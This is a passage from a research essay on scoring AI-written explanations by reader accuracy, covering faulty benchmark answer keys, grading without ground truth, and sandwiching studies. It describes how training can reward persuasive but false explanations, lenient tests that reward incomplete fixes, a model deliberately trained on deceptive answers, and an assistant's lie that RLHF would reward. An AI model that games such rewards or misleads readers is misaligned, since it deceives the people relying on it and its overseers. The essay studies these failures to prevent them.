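| Matches with the key on the other 20 | 6 | 18 |
| **Measured accuracy** | **62%** | **74%** |

The worse explanations now score 12 points higher on the reward. To match them, the truthful explanations would have to lead readers to the right answer on 85% of the sound questions instead of 70%. Recruiting more readers would only make developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

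Knowing how many labels are wrong doesn't help either. The truthful explanations score 62%, as they did with random errors. A developer who knew that 20% of the labels were wrong, and assumed the errors were random, could solve the formula for *a*. This gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90% for the explanations that follow the common view, although their readers are right only 58% of the time.

A language model could easily produce such explanations, since it learned from text that contains people's misconceptions. It could also pick up a key's mistakes during training. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and M. (2026) searched published test sets for wrong labels and traced many to mechanical labelling rules or to older datasets whose errors developers had copied unchanged. They also compared reward models, which score other models' outputs during reinforcement learning.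 One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and M. consider this consistent with test questions leaking into its training, or with its developers tuning it too closely to the test. The study involved no human readers, so the result shows only that a model can learn a key's errors.

Turtel and colleagues used a language model to record outcomes, and they treat its mistakes as noise because it was not shown the forecasts. This does prevent a forecast from influencing its own label. But two language models that learned from similar text may still misread the same news story in the same way, which would make their errors correlated.

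### How often hard answer keys are wrong

These problems matter little for trivia or school mathematics, where answer keys contain few errors, but the keys to harder questions have turned out to be much less reliable than their makers thought.

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organization Epoch AI. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and estimated that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June update addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. If the second reviewers' sample was typical, they had missed nearly nine errors in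 ten, so a low error rate from one more round of expert review is weak evidence that an answer key is correct.

SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can change real software, and it grades them by running tests on the result. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the whole set), while experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks were not reviewed this way, so the true share could be higher. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

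That lower figure leaves out tests that are too lenient, which OpenAI's engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks. In training, lenient tests may be more harmful than overly strict ones. Suppose a programmer reads a model's explanation of a bug and then writes a fix. If the test is too strict, it can reject a fix that works, and a good explanation goes unrewarded. A lenient test accepts incomplete fixes, so explanations that lead programmers to do less earn the full reward every time.

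Estimates of how many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong vary with the standard of proof. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. The audit found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published papers also contain mistakes, so a contradicted answer may still be right. This could partly explain why Phan and colleagues found a lower figure, 18%, for a similar group of subjects.

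Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as written, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. When the team retested seven models, scores rose by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 8 to 12 points on the exam as a whole. These figures imply that about a quarter of the questions had a fault that affected scores.

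The way the organizers chose questions probably explains many of these errors. They accepted a question only if leading AI models failed it, and a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong whenever the key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key. The models fail all 50, along with 150 of the 950 sound questions. The exam then has 200 questions, and 25% of them have a wrong answer in the key, compared with 5% of the submissions. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

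Developers who train models to write explanations could repeat this mistake. The most useful training questions seem to be those that people get wrong without help, but choosing questions this way also favors those with wrong labels.

Sometimes the key is right but the grading program marks a correct answer wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review answers that had been marked wrong on six physics tests. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the program gave no credit. On the three tests drawn from public sources, the physicists reviewed 152 of these answers and attributed only four to errors by the model.

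The audits also give some evidence on whether errors in real answer keys are random. In theory, correcting random errors leaves models in the same order and widens the gaps between them. Correcting Humanity's Last Exam did leave the seven models in the same order, apart from breaking a tie, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the defects follow systematic patterns, which differ from subject to subject. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites another audit, of tests in which models turn questions into database queries, where fixing the questions and reference answers changed which methods ranked highest.

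### What it costs to clean up a key

The simplest remedy is to remove doubtful questions, but this can eliminate much of a test. Ansari and colleagues cut the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 202 questions to 116, and the score of the model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The deletions alone could explain the rise, because the model had originally answered the equivalent of about 96 questions correctly, and 96 out of 116 is 83%. The new score's validity therefore depends on whether the physicists were right that all 86 deleted questions were flawed and not just difficult.

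They had also limited their review to questions that the model failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. This saves experts' time but misses errors that the model and the key share. In the example with the misconception, suppose one reader answers each question. Readers of the truthful explanations disagree with the key on 38 questions, and an audit of those would find 14 of the 20 wrong labels. Readers of the explanations that follow the common view disagree with the key on 26, and an audit of those would find only 2. Checking a random sample of all the questions could catch the shared errors too, but experts would spend most of their time confirming correct labels.

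Deleting questions also affects some subjects more than others. In physics, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, reviewers could not decide whether the answer was right for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check. They could usually decide in mathematics and biology. The team attempted repairs only in fields where experts can reliably check an answer, which excluded engineering and the humanities. A model trained on the remaining questions would get little practice at explaining those subjects, or at telling readers that a question has no clear answer.

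In forecasting, missing questions can be hard to notice. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down early in the year. Journalists stop writing about it, so a system that generates questions from the news is unlikely to generate one about its third-quarter revenue, even though the answer is clearly zero. Explanations trained without such cases could leave readers too confident that companies will survive.

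Repairing questions keeps more of the hard ones than dropping them does. Ansari and colleagues' physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions on a test of condensed matter theory, for example by adding an assumption that the answer depended on, and dropped only one. Repairs require specialists who can work out the right answer themselves, and there may be very few of them for some questions.

Developers can also keep a disputed question and use a probability as its label. If seven of ten experts answer "yes", the label is 0.7, and the reward for a reader's action *a* becomes

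reward = 0.7 · *U*(*a*, yes) + 0.3 · *U*(*a*, no)

If a correct action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, answering "yes" earns 0.7 and answering "no" earns 0.3. The difference is 0.4 instead of 1, so the question counts for less than one on which the experts agree. If the experts split evenly, the difference is zero.

When readers state probabilities, this kind of label can reverse the ranking of two explanations. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

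| Where the explanation leaves the reader | Label is the majority's "yes" | Label is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.2725 |

With the majority's answer as the label, the explanation that conceals the dispute earns more. With 0.7, the one that conveys it does.

This method needs several expert opinions per question, and the resulting label still isn't the probability that "yes" is true. For the suit, a label of 0.6 might express all there is to know, since the dispute was about how people use a word. But whether a patient has a disease is a matter of fact, and the experts may be wrong about it. When the retina specialists discussed their disagreements, they recognized disease that their majority vote had missed, so the split in their votes would have been a poor estimate of the truth. The label is even less reliable when most experts share a misconception. Nearly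 all physicists in 1880 would have said the aether existed, giving that claim a label close to 1, and deleting the questions on which experts disagree would not have removed it.

The panel that labels a question should do so before reading the explanation its label will help to reward. Suppose an explanation for a wrong answer persuades 90% of its readers. If the panel labels the question correctly without reading the explanation, 10% of the readers match the label. If the panel reads the explanation first and adopts its answer 40% of the time, the expected share of readers who match rises to 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%. Training would then favour explanations that sway panels. OpenAI's engineers formed a judgment from the task, its tests and the official solution before they looked at the automated analysis or the model's attempt. Ansari and colleagues' physicists examined the model's responses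 as part of their review, so a fluent but wrong derivation could have influenced some of their verdicts.

But a panel that never sees the explanation can't learn from it. If the explanation cites a decades-old paper that settles the question, the panel may still choose the wrong answer and penalize readers who were right. Developers could let the panel record its answer first, then read the explanation and flag anything that changes its mind. A second panel could check the cited evidence without seeing the argument. This would roughly double the expert time spent on these questions, and it would help only when the explanation rests on evidence that experts can check separately.

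## Can readers' judgments be scored without an answer?

When no panel can supply a label, developers can still score readers by comparing them with one another, checking whether a reader's beliefs are consistent with each other, asking specialists to rule out part of the answer, or asking the same reader again later. Researchers have built scoring rules on all four methods, but each rule rewards truth only under certain conditions.

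### Scoring people against each other

The simplest rule pays two people when their answers match. Suppose a doctor notices an unusual sign on a scan and thinks a rare disease is 60% likely. She expects a colleague who missed the sign to say 5%, so she does best by saying something close to 5% herself. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a different incentive to misreport, which arises when the colleague sees her report before giving his own. Under common payment formulas, two people who are very sure and roughly agree earn more than two unsure people who agree exactly. She then gains by exaggerating, because her report moves his in the same direction.

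Drazen Prelec proposed a cleverer rule in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gives answer *k* receives

score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ · log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer *j*, yⱼ is the share this respondent predicted, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term is never positive and is highest when the respondent predicts the shares exactly.

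Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Sixty say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them, while forty say no and expect 30% to agree.

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Score for the answer | Score for the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 81% | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| No | 40% | 16% | +0.95 | −0.02 |

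The minority's answer wins because people who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, while people who think it is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement.

Prelec proved that honesty is the best response to other people's honesty if there are very many respondents, they all share the same prior beliefs, and people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions about everyone else. The theorem is about honesty, so it doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is true. In the example, the winning answer is true only because the informed people foresaw the others' mistake. The evidence is also mainly about honesty. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

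Karger and colleagues ask only for the prediction in their own method. They divide forecasters with good track records into separate groups, and each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group. If she expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

A reader may also expect the other readers to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all build careful models and say 500 million. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone. Only the last outcome is useful, but the organizer can't recognize it because she doesn't know the answer. It becomes the only stable outcome if the others know that one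 of the three always does the work, and if they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices that all resolved less than four weeks later. One group could win $100 for being close to the real outcomes, and another for being close to an expert panel's forecasts. A control group could win the same prize in a lottery. The median error was −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the control group, in units of the control group's spread, where lower is better. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored on real outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against the panel.

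So predicting experts' judgments motivated people about as well as predicting events. However, only the participants' rewards were independent of the real outcomes. The 17 panel members had outstanding records on resolved questions and could win money for being close to the real outcomes. The results might be worse if nobody's pay ever depended on the truth.

The method can also make people ignore what they know. To score well, a forecaster who finds a useful article in an uncommon language should disregard it if she thinks the other team will miss it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

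In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest having forecasters predict each other's judgments on other questions that can't be scored objectively, including how insightful an explanation is, and scoring those predictions. This would be easy to organize. But it would measure what forecasters are expected to find insightful, so it would again reward approval, though at least the approval would come from people who are good at forecasting.

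In Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast *r* then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from *p* to *q* receives

payment = *r* · log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) · log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

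Someone who moved the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because too little new information arrives after them.

The final forecaster in a market has seen everyone's contribution, so her forecast can stand in for the true answer when the others are scored. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster can't profit by misleading others if enough of them forecast after her, and that honest reporting is an equilibrium. If everyone lazily repeats the same number, nobody moves the market and everyone scored against the final forecast earns zero. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that forecasters are rational and share a prior, and that their private information is independent once the true answer is fixed. They name empirical tests as the most important next step.

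*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of this field, casts doubt on settling an ordinary prediction market at its own final price, because nothing outside the market then gives the contracts any value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organizers settled the bets at the final prices. But the traders had expected the replication results to determine their payouts, so the market's accuracy is no evidence that settling at the final price works.

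### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction methods score an answer by how well it helps to predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied them to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Two models answer the same question, and a third, which can be much smaller, estimates how likely the second model's answer is before and after seeing the first model's answer.

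score = log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

If the small model gives the second answer a probability of 2% at first and 6% after seeing the first answer, the first model's reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who hasn't solved it can't predict what the solver will write. If all the models share the same priors, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove that this holds approximately for large, varied groups of models whose priors differ.

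To test this, they damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it with 120,000 pairs of answers, treating the one with the higher peer prediction score in each pair as better. The predicting model had only 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many. The repair restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. Small predictors were also good at recognizing answers from the misleading question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had produced with RLHF.

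These results are impressive for a method that uses no answer key, but the answers used for the repair came from four copies of one model, only one of which was told to deceive. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive copies. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller predictor, the honest copies still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

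The choice of predictor also matters. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so correct answers tended to score lower with the larger predictor. Qiu and colleagues attribute the better results of small predictors to the fact that a strong one can largely work out the answer alone and gains little from the first model's help. They recommend trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. This method therefore needs some labels too, though far fewer than a reward that uses one for every question.

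Results varied just as much by subject. The correlation between scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models share more of their prior beliefs in the sciences. If so, peer prediction works best in subjects that already have the most answer keys.

### When everyone has read the same explanation

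All these rules require people's errors to be at least partly independent. Readers of the same explanation violate this assumption, because a wrong explanation can mislead them all in the same way.

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Without help they are right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any explanation, right or wrong, convinces 90% of its readers. For the peer prediction scores, suppose also that the predictor has these figures.

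| What people read | Readers who are right | How often two readers agree | Peer prediction score | How often a reader agrees with someone who read nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 52% | 0.001 | 52% |
| Explanations of the right answer | 90% | 82% | 0.22 | 58% |
| Explanations of an answer picked by coin toss | 50% | 82% | 0.22 | 50% |
| Explanations of the wrong answer | 10% | 82% | 0.22 | 42% |

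If developers compare readers of the same explanation, all three kinds of explanation get the same reward and score far better than no explanation. Training would teach the model to be convincing but give it no incentive to argue for one answer over another.

One remedy is to compare readers with people who read nothing, as in the last column, which puts the three kinds in the right order. The unaided people's answers are in effect labels that are wrong at random 40% of the time. These errors shrink a 40-point gap between the right explanations and the coin tosses to 8 points, so developers need about 25 times as many questions to detect it as they would with perfect labels.

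The remedy fails when people without explanations do worse than chance. Shu and colleagues' volunteers mistook most AI-written posts for human ones, even when shown early explanations. If people who see no explanation do just as badly, scoring readers against them will reward explanations that make AI-written posts look human. People most need explanations on questions they tend to get wrong, but on those questions this comparison favours explanations that leave them wrong.

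The truth serum was designed for cases where a minority knows better, but it can still reward false answers here, because an explanation can influence what readers predict about other people as well as what they believe. Suppose an explanation convinces 60% of its readers and includes the claim that hardly anyone knows this, so that they all predict that only 20% of readers will give its answer. The first part of the score for that answer is then log 3, whether or not the answer is true. Collecting the predictions from people who haven't read the explanation would be worse, because any persuasive text makes its answer more common than they expected.

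Readers of an explanation, like readers of the article in an uncommon language, know something the comparison group doesn't. If developers pay them for matching that group, they have an incentive to ignore the explanation. Developers would have to pay readers in some other way and use the comparison only for the model's reward.

Comparing readers of two different explanations is more promising. Suppose a second model is right 80% of the time, makes its mistakes independently, and also convinces 90% of its readers. Those readers are right 74% of the time, and comparing against them requires about four times as many questions as using perfect labels, rather than 25 times as many. But independent mistakes are hard to ensure, since models from different developers are trained on much of the same text. Training could also make the mistakes less independent, because if both models are rewarded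 when their readers agree, both can drift toward whichever answer is easier to argue for.

Qiu and colleagues mixed models from different developers and found much the same pattern as with copies of one model. But those models were answering questions themselves, and the forecasters in Karger and colleagues' experiment had no explanations to read. Neither experiment shows how well these comparisons work with people who have just read a persuasive text.

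### Checking whether beliefs fit together

We can spot some mistakes without knowing the answer or asking a second person. Suppose that after reading an explanation, a reader gives a company a 30% chance of going bankrupt by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance by the end of 2028. Any bankruptcy by the end of 2027 also counts as one by the end of 2028, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

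A bettor could exploit this by selling her a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if the company fails by 2027, and buying one from her for 20 cents that pays $1 if it fails by 2028. He makes at least 10 cents whatever happens, and another dollar if the company fails during 2028. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), an earlier paper by Paleka and colleagues, uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how badly a forecaster's probabilities conflict.

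Replacing both of her numbers with 25% would improve her total Brier score in every possible case.

| What happens | 30% and 20% | 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt by the end of 2027 | 1.13 | 1.125 |
| Bankrupt during 2028 | 0.73 | 0.625 |
| Still in business at the end of 2028 | 0.13 | 0.125 |

So developers can be certain that her forecasts contain an error before anyone knows the outcome. They can also run such checks on questions that won't resolve for decades.

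Someone who believes that no company will ever go bankrupt can be perfectly consistent. Consistency is necessary for getting everything right, but far from sufficient. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent language models tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, so consistency is useful for comparing models that nobody has trained to be consistent. If consistency became the reward, this relationship could stop holding, as can happen with surrogate outcomes in medicine. An explanation could list consistent probabilities, and readers who copied them would pass every check.

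These checks are therefore better suited to penalizing explanations than to ranking them. If readers contradict themselves more after reading an explanation than before, something has gone wrong, whatever the right answer is.

### Experts who can only rule things out

Yin and colleagues use a form of partial knowledge common in hospitals. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be able to rule out the heart.

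Suppose a question has *K* possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty. The organizers pick one answer at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. If she says yes, they have an ordinary label. If she says no, they have an exclusion. A correct answer never gets excluded (assuming she makes no mistakes), while a wrong one has a 1 in *K* − 1 chance of being the one she excludes. This gives

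accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × the share of answers that specialists exclude

With four options, if the exclusions hit 10% of a model's answers, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%.

The same arithmetic can be used to reward explanations. With four options, a reader's answer earns −2 if it is the excluded option and 1 otherwise. A right answer always earns 1, while a wrong answer earns 1 two times out of three and −2 the other time, so a wrong answer averages zero. Averaged over many questions, this reward equals one computed from the full answer key.

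Comparing readers' answers with a specialist's exclusions also works when an explanation misleads all the readers. The specialist doesn't see the explanation, so persuading every reader of a wrong answer doesn't make her less likely to exclude it. An exclusion provides a fact about the question, whereas the other comparisons depend on what people happen to believe.

Exclusions give noisier accuracy estimates than ordinary labels. By Yin and colleagues' formula, it takes almost four exclusions to match the precision of one ordinary label for a model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, and about 71 for a model with 20% accuracy on 16-option questions. In one of their tests, sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, exclusions gave an average accuracy estimate of 11% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19%. The method did much better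 on US medical exam questions, where exclusions gave an estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key.

Yin and colleagues used the known answers to generate these exclusions by computer, so the exclusions were random and never ruled out a correct answer. This confirms the mathematics but provides no evidence about specialists, who may find absurd options much easier to rule out than tempting ones. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time, and all their wrong answers are the most tempting wrong option. Random exclusions would rule out a third of those wrong answers, or 10% of all answers. If specialists exclude the tempting option only a tenth of the time, they rule out 3% of all answers, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%. Explanations that led readers to the tempting option would get most of the credit given for a correct answer.

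Picking the option at random and requiring a verdict prevents specialists from choosing the easy ones, but it doesn't help a specialist who doesn't know the answer. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be divided up this way, for example by asking the engineers behind each part of a product whether a bug could have come from their part. Listing the possible effects of a new law seems harder.

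### What the reader thinks later

Developers can also score a reader against her own later judgment, made after she has heard more or seen what followed. Evan Hubinger proposed a version of this in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model writes arguments one at a time and gets a larger reward the further each one moves the first model's prediction. At the end the person states her belief, and the first model is trained on the difference between its prediction and that belief.

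A reward for moving someone's belief sounds like a reward for persuasion, as it was when the doctor's final belief took the place of the label. The difference is that the second model also gains by demolishing its own earlier arguments. If a misleading argument has an effective rebuttal, the first model learns to expect the rebuttal and stops reacting to the argument. Training settles down when no further argument would change the prediction. (In debate, by contrast, two models argue for opposing answers.)

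The final prediction is right only if hearing enough arguments leads the person to the truth. If a false argument persuades her and no rebuttal she can understand changes her mind, the system will settle on the false answer. Hubinger proposed this in theory and did not test it.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases ratings on consequences instead of further arguments. A person receives advice and makes a decision, a model simulates what happens next, and the person rates the advice only after seeing the simulated result. Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. She is delighted when she buys it, so ordinary RLHF would reward the lie. With RLHS, she sees a simulated week of use and learns that the feature is missing before she gives her rating.

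Liang and colleagues tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, and it produced more truthful and helpful advice than RLHF did. They also argue that simulating the results with the advising model itself can still reduce its incentive to mislead. This is plausible when the model has relevant information that it leaves out of its advice, because simulation can draw that information out. But simulation can't supply information the model lacks or correct its errors. If a model's information wrongly indicates that a treatment works, it will simulate patients who recover, and their doctors will rate the explanation highly.

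### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

The remaining option is to score the steps of the explanation instead of the reader's conclusion. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had launched hundreds of telescopes and kept the design that worked. They argue that AI systems should likewise work in steps that people can understand and check, especially for long-range forecasts and policy questions, where results come too late or never. They add that training a system on outcomes rewards it for finding ways to make the outcomes look good.

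In the best-known test, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained one grading model on human ratings of each step in a math solution and another on whether the final answer was right. Each model then chose the solution it rated highest from many attempts at each competition problem. The model trained on step ratings chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers.

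In mathematics, a solution with no wrong steps has the right answer. But an argument about unemployment after a change in the law can be wrong even if every step is reasonable, because it leaves out something important or gives a minor effect too much weight. Checking steps is most reliable in fields where people can often check the answer too.

For less formal reasoning, developers often write a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain, and have a model award points for each item. This reward is available immediately for any question. The developer UniPat AI trained a forecasting system this way on live questions about the future. Han and colleagues object that this leaves a gap between what the training rewards and what a forecaster is supposed to achieve, and they waited for the outcomes instead.

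The gap is widest when the rubric's author is mistaken, a risk that rubrics share with expert panels. In 1980, a doctor's rubric for explanations of stomach ulcers would probably have given points for discussing stress, diet and excess acid, but none for suspecting an infection. A bacterium was later found to cause most ulcers. Because a rubric is based on what its author already knows, it can teach a model to meet a field's current standard but is likely to penalize the model for going beyond it.

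Rubric writers can limit the damage by giving points for habits that have proved useful on many questions, such as checking how often similar events happen or stating what evidence would change the conclusion. But these items don't measure how the text affects its reader. Probably no rubric would have given points for highlighting random words in hotel reviews, although this helped people spot the deceptive ones.

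## Does sandwiching show that explanations help readers who cannot check them?

When experts know the right answer and readers don't, developers don't need these substitutes and can score the readers' answers against the experts'. Researchers call this kind of experiment sandwiching because the model's ability is between the readers' and the experts'. The aim is to practice, while experts can still catch mistakes, for a time when no expert can reliably check a model.

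### How the design works

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test of it. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model. They may question it, compare its answers or retrain it, but they may not use help from experts, including anything experts have already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts grade the results. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and start again.

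Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training have to get only sound advice from it. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only consistent answers. Doctors would later grade how well this worked.

Sandwiching supplies everything a reader-accuracy reward needs: an explanation from the model, a verdict from a non-expert who has read it, and the experts' answer as the label. But Cotra's experts grade only at the end of each round, because the goal is a method that works on the first attempt without them. A reader-accuracy reward needs their answer to every training question. Developers can partly preserve that goal by training on one set of expert-answered questions and testing on another, but they still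 need the experts' answers to both sets.

Paul Christiano described the idea before it was called sandwiching, in an essay on the website Arbital, *Human arguments and AI control*. He imagined experts who care neither about the truth nor about the person they advise. For example, a consumer choosing between financial products might be advised by a group of finance professionals and control only how they are paid. She could ask one for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and pay whichever is more persuasive. Researchers could then compare her choice with the one the experts would have made if they had cared. Christiano wanted to use human experts because the AI systems of the time couldn't explain themselves well enough. He warned that people might make the test too easy, since they may follow the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would benefit them, or may be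 bad at deception.

Irving and Askell (2019) made the broader case for such experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that how human reasoning, emotion and bias affect the training of AI systems is an empirical question, so researchers have to study people to answer it.

### People and a model together

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists mostly of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY's questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. The answer keys took the place of the experts. The model was a chatbot with 52 billion parameters, weak by today's standards, and participants could question it however they liked.

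| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did much better than unaided people or the model alone. But the experiment was small, with four people per task answering 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues had hired five per task, but dropped one from each group who scored far above the rest without help (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). Dropping them was reasonable because sandwiching requires readers who know less than the model, but they were also the people the model was least likely to help.

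Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This feedback would be impossible on questions without known answers. The feedback seems to have made little difference, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

According to their notes, participants answering exam questions learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer, and often asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

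The participants also became more confident, sometimes too confident. When the four participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on stories. Bowman and colleagues observed people accepting plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

### How much of the gain came from what people already knew?

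Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that many participants had simply answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would outscore both the person alone and the model alone without anyone evaluating an explanation.

To estimate roughly how much such a strategy could achieve, suppose people know the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest.

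accuracy alone = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

An accuracy of 57.2% on the exam questions implies that *k* is about 43%. If people accept the model's answer to the other 57%, and the model is right 57.2% of the time on those, then

accuracy with the model = 43% + 57% × 57.2% = 75.6%

The actual figure was 75.4%. For the stories, the same calculation predicts 72.0%, almost five points below the actual 76.8%.

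The close match on the exam questions is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people always know whether they can answer a question, and that the model does as well on the questions people can't answer as on the rest. Questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too, so pure deference would probably have scored somewhat less than 75.6%. Careful questioning may have made up the difference, but we can't determine from the experiment how much it contributed.

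Recchia and colleagues looked for evidence in the original conversations. On exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This could be because people asked little or nothing when they already knew the answer, or because hard questions led to longer conversations, so the counts don't show that questioning the model was useless. On the story questions, conversation length was not related to accuracy.

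A gain from readers' own knowledge is real, but it would shrink as models improve. Once a model knows nearly everything its readers know, the readers can add little by answering some questions themselves.

### Questions on which readers know very little

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own on subjects that participants were likely to know little about. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that almost nobody speaks. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three-quarters of the questions.

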